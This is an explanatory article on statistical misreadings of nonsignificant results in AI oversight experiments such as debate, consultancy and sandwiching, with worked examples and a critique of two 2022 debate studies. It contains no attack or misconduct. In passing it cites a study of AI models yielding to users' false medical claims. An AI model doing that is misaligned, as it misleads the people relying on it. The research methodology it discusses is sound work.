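# Misreading nonsignificant results in AI oversight research and commentary

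## What a nonsignificant result in an oversight experiment can show

An oversight experiment tests how well a person or a weaker AI model can judge the answers of a stronger AI system. The researchers choose questions whose correct answers they know, hide those answers from the judge, and count how often the judge answers correctly. Then they give the judge help, such as a written debate between two AI systems, and count again. If judges do clearly better with the help, people might use the same kind of help to supervise systems whose work they could not check without it.

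Many of the comparisons in this research are statistically nonsignificant, which means, roughly, that chance could easily have produced a difference as large as the one observed. Researchers and commentators often overstate this result in titles, abstracts and blog posts. Some claim that the help made no difference, and others report an encouraging trend. The numbers usually support neither claim.

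### Judges, debaters and advisers

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task in hand. When Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, no AI system broadly exceeded human abilities, so they used sandwiching, a design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Sandwiching tests oversight on tasks where the model is more capable than the non-expert judges but less reliable than experts. The judges must get good answers out of the model without any expert's help. Experts, or an existing answer key, are used only at the end to mark the result. The judges are in much the same position as people overseeing a system more capable than any human, except that here somebody can find the mistakes.

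Amplification means giving a human evaluator AI help so that the two together can judge what the human could not judge alone. In the simplest version, the evaluator chats with an assistant and tries to catch its mistakes. In other versions, a model writes a critique of the answer under review.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two debaters argue for competing answers, or for and against one answer, and a judge decides who is right. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a debater on the wrong side will eventually say something its opponent can refute. The full protocol trains the debaters to win. Researchers can also approximate it by prompting an ordinary model to argue each side, which takes far fewer resources but is not equivalent.

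An experiment can show whether the opponent matters only if it includes a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used consultancy as this comparison. In consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The judges answered questions about a story they could not read, relying on what the debaters or the adviser wrote and quoted from it. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it would choose.

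Most of these experiments, whatever the protocol, compare judges' accuracy under two conditions. The conclusions anyone can draw depend on how large a difference chance alone could have produced.

### Seventy right against seventy-seven

In an invented example, judges get 70 of 100 questions right on their own and 77 of 100 right with an AI assistant. Statisticians call each set of 100 judgments an arm. Assume for now that all the judgments are independent, as if 200 people had each answered a different question.

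Nobody doubts the count, but the accuracy the researchers want to know is still uncertain because the hundred questions are only a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide for people who test language models, usefully treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody has seen. The researchers want to know about accuracy over that whole pool, and another draw would have given somewhat different scores.

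The standard error measures how far an observed difference typically strays from the true one through the luck of the draw. For a difference between two proportions it is

SE = √[ a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m ]

where a and b are the two accuracies and n and m are the numbers of judgments behind them. With 0.70, 0.77 and 100 judgments in each arm, this gives √(0.00210 + 0.00177), or about 0.062. So the difference is 7 percentage points, its standard error is 6.2 points, and the observed result lies only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

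The p-value turns that distance into a probability. It is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the help had no effect and every other assumption behind the calculation held. Here p is about 0.26, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less, so this one is nonsignificant.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misinterpretations, the first of which is taking the p-value for the probability that the hypothesis under test is true. A p-value of 0.26 does not mean there is a 26% chance that the assistant is useless, or that luck alone produced the 7 points. The calculation assumes that only luck was operating, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption.

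A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data under the statistical model. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the example, it runs from about −5 points to about +19. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that judges give five fewer right answers per hundred with the assistant, or nineteen more.

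The "95%" means that, if the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals computed this way will contain the true effect, not that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it. Intervals seem to reduce misreading but don't eliminate it. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), people who see results with intervals make fewer flat statements that an effect is present or absent, although many still overstate how sure they can be that the interval contains the true value.

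### What a hundred judgments can detect

Power is the probability that a study gives a significant result if the true effect has a stated size. Suppose the assistant raises judges' accuracy from 70% to 80%, which would remove a third of their mistakes. With 100 judgments per arm, the standard error of the difference is about 6.1 points, so the observed difference must be at least roughly 12 points for p to fall below 0.05. If the true difference is 10 points, the chance of observing one that large is about 38%. The experiment would therefore give a nonsignificant result more often than not, even though the assistant works.

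The same numbers, rearranged, give the sample a study needs for 80% power, the usual target:

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) ] / (b − a)²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power target. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% requires about 290 judgments per arm, nearly three times what the invented study has. Miller gives a more general version, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a similar calculation for two proportions.

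One can also fix the number of judgments and solve for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect a study would detect with a stated power. With 100 judgments per arm and a starting accuracy of 70%, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 16 points, so the assistant would have to raise the judges' accuracy to about 86%. If the true gain were exactly the 7 points observed, the power would be about 20%.

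The table shows how these quantities change with the size of the study. All rows assume independent judgments and unaided accuracy of 70%.

| Judgments per arm | p-value if the scores are 70% and 77% | 95% interval around that 7-point difference | Power to detect a true rise from 70% to 80% | Minimum detectable effect at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | −5 to +19 | 38% | 16 points |
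| 290 | 0.055 | −0.2 to +14 | 80% | 10 points |
| 620 | 0.005 | +2 to +12 | 98% | 7 points |
| 2,000 | below 0.001 | +4 to +10 | above 99% | 4 points |

The observed gain in the second column is the same in every row, yet p ranges from 0.26 to less than 0.001. A p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the study, so it does not show by itself how large the effect is.

Low power also distorts significant results. In the 100-judgment study, only observed gains of 12 points or more count as significant, so if the true gain is 10, every significant result in favour of the assistant overstates the gain. Greenland and colleagues note more generally that selecting results for presentation because p is below 0.05 tends to exaggerate effects. A small literature can thus contain inflated successes alongside so-called failures from studies that had little chance of reaching significance.

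### From "nonsignificant" to "no effect"

If a write-up of the invented study were titled "AI Help Does Not Improve Judging", the only support for that claim would be a p-value above 0.05. But zero is just one of the values inside the interval. Testing the hypothesis that the true gain is 10 points gives a p-value of about 0.63, so a 10-point gain fits these results better than no gain does. A 14-point gain fits exactly as well as no gain, because 14 and zero are equally far from the observed 7.

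Greenland and colleagues state as a rule that whenever p is below 1, some other hypothesis is more compatible with the data than the one tested. They consider it a mistake to say that a study with a nonsignificant result found "no evidence" of an effect, unless the observed difference is exactly zero. This is stricter than ordinary scientific usage, and many careful authors would break the rule, but it is hard to fault on the arithmetic because judges with the assistant did get seven more questions right.

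In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the classic short statement of this problem, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a medical trial "negative" when it had failed to show a significant difference, because the word implies that the treatments were shown to be equal. Their example was a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, a drug (octreotide) and an injection procedure (sclerotherapy). The trial enrolled 100 patients, although its own reported calculation called for 1,800. With 100 patients, it had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference its investigators cared about existed, which is about the same as the chance of a false positive if there were no difference. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

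Statisticians who disagree about much else agree that a nonsignificant result should not be treated as evidence for the null hypothesis, the hypothesis of no effect. *Statistical significance and its critics* (2022), which defends significance tests against calls to retire them, also calls this a fallacy, because anyone who reasoned this way would very often declare real effects absent.

A nonsignificant result can still be good evidence that an effect is small. If the invented study had 2,000 judgments per arm and scores of 70.0% and 70.5%, the p-value would be about 0.73 and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −2.3 to +3.3 percentage points. If the researchers had decided beforehand that a gain under 5 points would be too small to matter, they could fairly report that the assistant gave no meaningful gain in this set-up. This is an informative null, a nonsignificant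 result whose confidence interval excludes effects large enough to matter. The conclusion rests on the narrow interval, and the large p-value adds no support. Formal tools for the same purpose include equivalence tests and Bayes factors, which Halsey (2025) recommends to biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Even an informative null doesn't rule out larger effects with certainty, because the interval depends on the statistical model's assumptions and on the conventional 95% level.

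Even if a study had 90% power to detect an effect, a nonsignificant result does not necessarily favour "no effect" over that effect. Greenland and colleagues note that it is easy to construct examples in which the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10 for the null and above 0.10 for the alternative, so the data fit the alternative better. Power describes the study's plan, so it can't replace the estimate and its interval in interpreting the results.

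### From "nonsignificant" to "a promising trend"

A researcher who hoped the assistant would work may write, from the same 70 and 77, that accuracy "trended upward with AI help", then build the discussion on that claim. It is no better supported than the opposite conclusion. The interval extends down to −5, so the data are compatible with an assistant that makes judges slightly less accurate. If the assistant had no effect, about one study in eight would still show a gain of 7 points or more.

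The more comparisons a paper makes, the more tempting it is to read nonsignificant differences as trends. An oversight paper may test several protocols on several datasets with several judges, and even if none of the protocols had any effect, about half of the differences would still lean in the hoped-for direction. Calling only those differences trends is a form of selection that the ordinary p-value doesn't account for. *evalci* guards against a related abuse by running every pairwise comparison and correcting the p-values across all of them, so that a user cannot report only a flattering subset.

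The report should still include the 7 points, because they are the study's best single estimate, and several such estimates may together provide evidence of an effect. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies, each with p = 0.10. None is significant alone, but a standard method of combining them gives an overall p of 0.01. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five had shown a significant effect, but the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. They say the lack of significance in most of the individual trials led to a long delay before doctors appreciated the value of streptokinase.

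Nonsignificant differences that mostly run in the same direction across studies can be evidence of an effect, but only once someone has combined all the studies, including those that found the opposite. A single nonsignificant difference supports little more than a statement of its size and uncertainty, such as "the observed difference was 7 points, with an interval from −5 to +19."

### "It works here but not there"

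Suppose the same researchers run a second experiment with a stronger assistant and new judges. The judges get 70 of 100 questions right on their own and 84 with the assistant, a gain of 14 points with a p-value of about 0.017. The two results alone do not show that the strong assistant helps while the weak one does not, or that the value of help depends on the assistant's ability, though it is tempting to draw either conclusion.

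Neither experiment tested that claim, which concerns the difference between the two gains, 14 minus 7, or 7 points. The standard error of this difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 8.6 points. This gives a p-value of about 0.41 and an interval from about −10 to +24 points. On this evidence, the weaker assistant could easily be just as good.

The best-known description of the mistake is the title of Gelman and Stern's 2006 paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*. Gelman had already worked through an example in a blog post, *the difference* (2005), in which two experiments estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is clearly significant and the second clearly is not, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, which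 is far from significant.

Two runs of an identical experiment could quite ordinarily produce p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most readers would describe as "nothing" and "strong evidence", as Gelman shows in a 2019 post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*. These p-values correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, and the gap between the estimates is only 1.1 times its own standard error. This goes further than the familiar complaint that 0.05 is an arbitrary line, since almost everyone already accepts that p = 0.048 and p = 0.052 are practically the same result.

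Two studies can observe the same effect and still differ in whether it is statistically significant. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both observe a difference of exactly 3. The standard error is 2 in one and 1 in the other, so p is 0.13 in the first and 0.003 in the second. Studies often differ in significance even when the effect is real. If each of two studies has 80% power, the chance that exactly one reaches significance is 32%. At the 38% power of the invented study, it is about 47%.

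The remedy is to test the claimed difference between effects directly, which statisticians call testing the interaction. *Interaction effect*, a methods article on such designs, warns that a significant change in the experimental group and a nonsignificant one in the control group do not establish that nothing happened in the control group. Comparing two gains involves the noise of four percentages, while a single gain involves two, so detecting a difference of the same size takes about twice as many judgments in every arm. Oversight studies that are barely large enough to show whether a protocol helps will usually be too small to show whom it helps more, or with which debaters it helps more.

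### From one set-up to a whole method

Even an informative null result is limited to the conditions tested. Suppose the 2,000-judgment study is sound and the assistant gave no worthwhile gain. The study used one assistant, one chat window, one kind of question and one group of judges. If the questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, as Miller does, the interval covers the uncertainty from that sampling. It does not account for how the result might change with a better assistant, harder questions, or judges with an hour of practice. The study therefore can't support a general claim that AI help does not improve judgments.

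Null results about debate are especially easy to overgeneralize, because the word covers so many different procedures. The debaters may be people or models, trained to win or merely prompted. The judge may end the exchange after one round or ask questions for ten, and may or may not see quotations from the source text. A study in which prompted models exchange two short speeches tests only one of these many combinations. If it finds no benefit, the reason may be that debate does not help or that these debaters argued badly. A single null result cannot distinguish between these explanations, even if it is based on many judgments.

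When an oversight experiment gives a positive result, researchers often list the ways it might fail to carry over to stronger systems or harder tasks. A report of a null result needs the same list, since that result might not carry over either.

### When judgments share a judge or a question

All the figures so far are for a hypothetical study in which 200 people answer 200 unrelated questions. Real oversight studies rarely look like that. Judges are expensive to recruit and train, so a few judges each answer many questions. Each person Bowman and colleagues hired worked on every question. For each task, their results in a given condition rest on 400 judgments, made by only four people answering the same hundred questions.

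Judgments by the same person resemble one another because some people are better at the task. If the invented study has five judges in each arm, each answering 20 questions, and one arm happens to get two unusually good judges, 40 of that arm's 100 judgments are more likely to be correct. Researchers can learn more about those two people from their extra judgments, but little about judges in general.

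The standard correction is the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as

DE = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of judgments in each cluster (here, from each judge) and ρ, the intraclass correlation, expresses how alike judgments in the same cluster are. At ρ = 0 the clusters make no difference. At ρ = 1 every judgment after a judge's first is redundant. In practice, according to the same article, most values lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide.

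With ρ = 0.1 and 20 judgments per judge, the design effect is 2.9, so the 100 judgments in each arm carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. The standard error rises from 6.2 points to 10.6, and the interval widens to about −14 to +28. The researchers would need roughly 840 judgments per arm instead of 290, or 42 judges per arm, to get back to 80% power for a rise from 70% to 80%.

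Sharing a question has the same effect. Ten people who all answer the same ten questions produce a hundred judgments, but if one question is misleading, it is likely to mislead all ten people. Even weak correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of AI models that yield to users' false medical claims, the plan for checking an AI judge against human raters had 480 items on just ten medical questions. With 48 items per question, an intraclass correlation of only 0.05 gives a design effect of 3.35, so the 480 items carry about as much information as 143 independent ones. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test in which many questions concern the same passage, standard errors were about three times as large once the calculation accounted for the shared passages.

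Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied the shared-rater problem in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They simulated comparisons between two AI models by resampling real human ratings, with and without keeping track of which rater had judged which items. On 350 conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people, a comparison of accuracy with 5,000 ratings gave p = 0.045 when the simulation tracked the raters and 0.019 when it ignored them. On a collection of social media comments, where the same raters had worked through batches of 20, several measures needed five times as many ratings to reach significance when the simulation accounted for the batches.

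A study's design can also make its estimate more precise. If the same judges work in both arms, a sharp judge raises both scores, and the advantage largely cancels when the analyst compares each judge's two scores. Using the same questions in both arms has the same benefit, provided that nobody answers the same question both with and without help. Say the invented study used the same 100 questions in both arms, and that 12 of them went from wrong to right with the assistant while 5 went from right to wrong. The gain is still 7 points, but the standard error of these paired differences is about 4.1 points, and the interval narrows to roughly −1 to +15. Miller recommends pairing wherever it is practicable and calls the reduction in variance "free". The correction a study needs therefore depends on how the researchers assigned judges and questions, and a reader cannot work it out from the total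 number of judgments alone.

The usual corrections are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters and estimates that with 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. An oversight experiment with 15 or 20 judges is within that 11-to-20 range, and one with four judges is well below it.

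Michael and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their tests treat the debates as independent, which is not strictly true. They drew several questions from each story, held more than one debate on some questions, and had a different mix of participants across conditions. They added robustness checks for that reason.

When researchers ignore positive correlation of this kind and do not pair their comparisons, their intervals are too narrow and their p-values too small. After the correction, a nonsignificant result is still nonsignificant, but its interval is wider, so it is even weaker ground for saying that nothing happened. A significant result may become nonsignificant. With a design effect of only 1.5, a p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.08, so the correction alone can remove a contrast between a "significant" result and a "nonsignificant" one.

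## Two 2022 studies titled as showing that debate does not help

In 2022 a research group at New York University published two studies on whether people answer hard questions more accurately after reading opposing arguments about the answer: *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) and a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The single-turn study used thousands of judgments by 194 people, and its data leave room for very little benefit under the conditions tested. The two-turn study had about 13 judges in its main analysis, and its data are compatible with anything from a small benefit to a substantial harm. Anyone who saw only the titles would probably give the two findings equal weight.

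### Ninety seconds with a 5,000-word story

Both experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Bowman (2022), senior author on both papers, explained the purpose in a forum post, *A Small Negative Result on Debate*. Reading a story properly takes about 20 minutes, and people with no time limit get about 90% of the questions right. The group wanted a way to get reliable answers from someone who had not spent those 20 minutes. The experiments are therefore a step towards sandwiching, with reading time in place of expertise.

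In the single-turn study, 14 freelance writers read the stories in full. The group paired each correct answer with one tempting wrong answer, and a writer argued for one of the two in at most 500 characters, plus one to three quotations from the story ("snippets"). Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The group used human writers because language models at the time handled long texts poorly, and Bowman expected skilled people's arguments to better show whether the approach had promise.

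The judges were 194 crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds for each question. In one condition they had only the passage, which they could scroll through and search. In another they also had both sides' snippets, and in a third they had the snippets and the arguments. Workers alternated between conditions in a random, balanced order, and no worker judged the same question under more than one condition.

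Parrish and colleagues show overall accuracy only in a chart, but an appendix gives percentages for three groups of questions, divided by how the researchers selected the wrong answer. In one group, the wrong answer had fooled most readers working under a time limit when the makers of QuALITY tested the questions. In another, it was the one that people who had read the whole story considered most tempting. In the third group, which contains about half the questions, the wrong answer met both criteria.

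| Why the group chose the wrong answer | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments | Change when arguments are added to snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met both criteria | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% | −1.6 points |
| Fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% | −2.8 points |
| Tempting to full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% | −4.6 points |

Adding snippets improved workers' results in every row, and adding arguments to the snippets lowered them. About half of the questions are in the first row, so the overall loss from adding arguments must be roughly 2 to 3 points, regardless of how the remaining questions divide between the other two rows.

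### How much benefit the single-turn data leave room for

Parrish and colleagues conclude that there was "no clear effect of the arguments". They report neither a significance test nor an interval for this effect, although it is the subject of the paper's title. They do give p-values for side questions, such as whether workers prefer longer arguments (p = 0.001).

The size of the study is enough to estimate a rough confidence interval. The released data contain 2,944 arguments, two for each of 1,472 questions. The release leaves out stories from QuALITY's non-public test set, so the group may have collected more. Three workers judged each question, and the chart shows results from none correct to all three correct in every condition. Workers were also not allowed to judge the same question under two conditions, a rule that would be unnecessary if each question appeared in only one. The most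 likely design is therefore three judgments of every question in every condition, or 4,416 judgments per condition.

With accuracies of about 73% and 71%, the standard error of the difference, treating all the judgments as independent, is

SE = √[ (0.73 × 0.27 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 4,416 ] ≈ 0.0096

or just under 1 point, so a 95% interval extends about 1.9 points on either side of the estimate. If the estimate is −2.7, in the middle of the possible range, the interval runs from about −4.5 to −0.8. On this calculation the arguments did not merely fail to help. They made the workers significantly less accurate, with a p-value of around 0.006.

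That p-value is too small, because each worker contributed about 23 judgments per condition and Parrish and colleagues found large variation between workers. An intraclass correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of about 3.2 and widen the interval to roughly −6 to +1. The harm would then no longer be significant, but the interval would still exclude all but a very small benefit.

The estimate may be less precise for two other reasons. The 1,472 questions come from only 112 stories, so many share a passage, a problem Miller found in DROP. This matters less here because all three conditions seem to have used the same stories. If the group instead split the questions among the conditions, each condition would have about 1,470 judgments, and the uncorrected interval would be about 3.2 points either way. After allowing for clustering, its upper end would be a gain of 2 or 3 points.

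Under the more likely design, the interval would include a 5-point gain only if the design effect were about 17. With 23 judgments per worker, that requires an intraclass correlation of about 0.7, but most reported values are below 0.20. Nothing in the paper suggests that workers differed that much.

Whether a gain is large enough to matter depends on the aim, which was unusually clear here. Workers with the passage and snippets answered about 73% of questions correctly, and unhurried readers about 90%. If anything, the true gap is larger, because the unhurried readers chose from four options and the workers from only two. The arguments would have succeeded if they had closed a good part of this 17-point gap. On any plausible assumption about clustering, the data exclude a gain of even a quarter of the gap. The null result is therefore fairly informative about a judge with 90 seconds, a searchable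 text and two independently written arguments.

The title "Arguments Slightly Reduce Accuracy" would have been just as informative, although it would have needed a proper test to support it. In the forum post, Bowman instead wrote that annotators answered "at the same low accuracy with and without the arguments". That ignores a difference of 2 or 3 points, which matters little because the group was asking whether people could answer reliably.

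### Which baseline the word "help" refers to

The single-turn paper's title depends on a choice of baseline that is easy to miss. Workers given snippets and arguments did 3.7, 1.0 and 5.2 points better in the three groups of questions than workers given only the passage. The overall gain is between 2 and 4.5 points. An interval around the midpoint of that range runs from about +1.5 to +5, before any correction for clustering.

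If debate includes the quotations that each side picks out, then it did help somewhat, and only the written explanations failed to add anything. Parrish and colleagues blur this distinction in their introduction when they write that explanations do not improve accuracy "compared to baseline conditions without those explanations". Workers who saw only the passage also had no explanations, and they did worst of all.

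The snippets-only baseline is still the right one for isolating the effect of the arguments, and the authors say plainly in the abstract that the snippets helped. But in many debate protocols, including the one Michael and colleagues used, the quotations are part of the debate. The title therefore makes it easy to conclude, wrongly, that judges got nothing from the two writers' efforts.

The time limit also matters. Two full-length arguments with the average number of full-length snippets come to nearly 400 words, which takes about a minute and a half to read at an ordinary pace. In an early round with a 60-second limit, several workers complained that they had too little time for the arguments. The group tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in this pilot and found virtually no difference, although they concede that 120 seconds may still be too short.

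Of the 91 workers who completed a follow-up survey, 21 reported ignoring the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The comparison therefore measures the effect of offering arguments, which is smaller than the effect of reading them if a quarter of the workers ignore them. Correcting for that would change a limit of +1 to about +1.3, so any benefit from the arguments in this set-up would still be small.

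In the survey, accuracy also did not differ significantly between workers who said they read the arguments and workers who said they ignored them. Parrish and colleagues give no interval for this comparison either, and it is a much weaker one. If workers' individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing 51 users of the arguments with 21 non-users would give a margin of error of about 5 points. Workers also chose whether to read the arguments, so the two groups may have already differed in ability.

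Within the paper, the authors are careful about how far the finding extends. The abstract accurately states that they "do not find that explanations in our set-up improve human accuracy". In the discussion, they call the study limited in scope and "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of the approach. They also note that neither writer answered the other, and that the strength of debate may lie in rebuttal.

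That caveat is compatible with the title, since a study can give strong evidence about one narrow set-up but weak evidence about a whole method. The title names the protocol, the judges and the task but omits the 90-second limit, which is arguably the most restrictive condition.

### A round of counter-arguments and a new kind of judge

The follow-up tested the authors' suggestion about rebuttal. New freelance writers wrote counter-arguments, each responding to one argument from the single-turn study. In a sample of four stories, the researchers judged that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect ones clearly responded to their targets. They rated the quality of all the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so poor writing is not the obvious explanation for the results, although the raters were members of the research team.

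Parrish and colleagues also changed the judges, the time limit and the form of the answer. They hired 32 freelancers for a pilot and invited the 16 most accurate to continue. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment instead of 90 seconds. They answered on a seven-point slider from confidence in one answer to confidence in the other, where the middle meant abstaining.

Each judge answered a question twice, first after the opening material and again after the counter-arguments. At both stages of the comparison condition, judges saw the passage and snippets but no arguments. There was no passage-only condition because the researchers considered the value of snippets already established.

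The researchers also varied the payments. At first, a judge did best by abstaining unless at least 60% sure of the answer. When the judges turned out to be more confident than expected, the researchers raised this threshold to 75% by changing the bonuses. The paper calls these schemes "simple" and "encourage abstain"; the table below labels them weak and strong.

| Incentive to abstain | Judgment | Arguments shown | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct, leaving out abstentions |
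|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | First | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Weak | First | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Weak | Second | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Weak | Second | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Strong | First | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Strong | First | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Strong | Second | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
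| Strong | Second | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

The last column is calculated from the others by division. Parrish and colleagues express the same thing as the ratio of correct to incorrect answers.

The eight rows are the cells of a 2 × 2 × 2 repeated-measures design, in which three factors have two levels each and every judge contributes to every combination. The matching analysis of variance starts from each judge's average in each cell. To test the effect of arguments, it compares the average gap between the argument and no-argument cells with how much that gap varies from judge to judge. The result is an F statistic, which for a two-level factor is the square of the t statistic.

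Leaving out abstentions, Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of any of the three factors on accuracy, and no significant interaction between them.

### How little thirteen judges can exclude

The only F statistic in the paper is F(1,12) = 13.2, for the effect of the payment scheme on the full seven-point answers. The 12 is the number of judges minus one, so the analysis apparently included 13 judges, although 16 had been invited. The paper does not explain the difference.

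For the arguments, the factor in the title, the paper reports only that there was no main effect. If it had included the F value, a reader could have calculated the standard error of the difference, which equals the size of the difference divided by the square root of F. "No main effect" implies only that F was below about 4.75, the threshold for p = 0.05 with 13 judges. That puts a lower limit on the standard error but no upper limit, so the confidence interval could be very wide.

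Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of judgments. An appendix table of expected earnings assumes 200 responses, but only to illustrate how the bonuses were set. The reported percentages narrow down the number, because each must be a whole number of answers divided by the number of questions judged. If the table of percentages pools all judges' answers, totals of 286 questions without arguments and 324 with them reproduce the percentages under the weak incentive, and totals of 270 and 218 do so under the strong incentive. Larger totals could also fit, so these are reconstructions and the following intervals are only rough.

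For the second judgments, which come after the full two-turn debate, the reconstruction gives these results when abstentions are left out and the answers count as independent:

| Comparison | Estimated effect of arguments | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive to abstain | −3.3 points | −10 to +3 |
| Strong incentive to abstain | 0.0 points | −8 to +8 |
| Both incentives combined | −1.9 points | −7 to +3 |

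The combined interval excludes a large benefit, but it includes both a small benefit and a loss of 7 points. The combined comparison had 80% power to detect an effect of about 7 points. That was enough to detect a gain that closed much of the gap to a full reader, but not to distinguish a slightly useful procedure from a slightly harmful one.

Clustering adds to the uncertainty. Each judge gave roughly 20 answers per cell, which widens the interval if judges respond to arguments differently, but the same judges worked with and without arguments, which narrows it. Without the judge-by-judge data, nobody can tell which effect was stronger. Either way, 13 people are a small sample for a claim about human judges, particularly since the group had selected them for doing well.

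The effect of the second turn bears most directly on the title. Under the weak incentive, accuracy fell between the first and second answers from 81.4% to 81.0% for judges without arguments and from 78.1% to 77.7% for judges with them. Under the strong incentive, both groups gained about a point. The counter-arguments thus made almost no observed difference beyond any effect of the extra snippets that came with them.

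This null result may be more precise than the others because the same person answered the same question both times, but the paper gives no interval for it. It may also have little to do with the value of rebuttal, because the judges had committed to an answer before they saw the counter-arguments, and people may be slow to move a slider they set a minute ago. A judge who saw the whole exchange before answering might have used it differently.

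### Three readings of one set of results

The two-turn paper is only four pages long without its references and appendix, and it contains three mutually inconsistent interpretations of these numbers.

The abstract concludes that "debate is not a helpful format" for reading comprehension questions. The sentence before it, that people perform similarly with and without arguments, fairly describes the observed accuracies. But the conclusion generalizes from a nonsignificant difference under one short protocol to debate on a whole class of questions. Within a year, the same group had a positive result on questions from the same collection. Michael and colleagues found that judges who could not see the passage were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with consultancy.

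The results section gives a different "main take-away", that arguments are "slightly harmful to accuracy" if judges have little reason to abstain, and adds in brackets that the difference is not statistically significant. This treats a nonsignificant trend as a finding, though here the trend is an unwelcome one. The disclosure is honest, but a nonsignificant difference should not be the main takeaway. The conclusion omits the caveat and calls debate "potentially harmful to human accuracy". That is strictly true, since an interval from −10 to +3 allows for harm, but the interval also allows for help, and nobody would have written "potentially helpful" from the same data.

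The remaining interpretation concerns high stakes. The paper's introduction states that when judges have a strong reason to abstain, "there is no effect of the (counter-)arguments". A later passage is more tentative, suggesting that arguments may be more harmful in low-stakes settings and possibly have no effect in higher-stakes ones. On the reconstructed numbers, the interval for the high-stakes effect extends about 8 points in each direction, so it easily includes the 3.3-point loss that the paper treats as harm under the other payment scheme.

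The contrast between low and high stakes has a further problem. It implies that the effect of arguments depends on incentives, but the paper's analysis of variance showed no significant interactions. By the same rough method as before, the two effects differ by 3.3 points, with an interval from about −7 to +13. Describing one effect as harmful and the other as absent treats the difference between them as established, even though the paper reports the nonsignificant interactions only a few lines earlier.

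The contrast also depends on how one counts abstentions. If the measure is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, the arguments lowered it by 2.0 and 2.6 points under the weak incentive, and by 2.7 and 2.0 points under the strong one. The apparent harm is then about the same at both levels. It seems to disappear under the strong incentive only when abstentions are excluded, because judges who saw arguments abstained 2 to 3 points more often under that incentive. One would therefore draw different conclusions from the same table for a system in which abstentions do no harm than for one in which they are as bad as errors.

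The researchers also did not assign the incentives at random. After the earlier rounds, they collected feedback from the judges, reminded them that abstaining was far better than a wrong answer, and raised the incentive to abstain. By then the judges had more practice. Even a significant interaction could therefore have reflected experience or a different batch of questions rather than the incentives.

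Small differences in a table like this can easily be used to support almost any conclusion. According to the paper, judges are least likely to be wrong when they see arguments and have a strong incentive to abstain. The error rate is 13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without, a difference of less than one answer on 218 questions.

### The case for the two titles

The best defence of both titles is that they describe what happened. The researchers gave people arguments, looked for an improvement and observed none. In ordinary English, "it doesn't help" often means only "we tried it and it didn't help", and few readers would expect a title to contain a confidence interval. Both titles also specify the number of turns, the kind of judge and the kind of question, while many titles reporting positive results are less specific.

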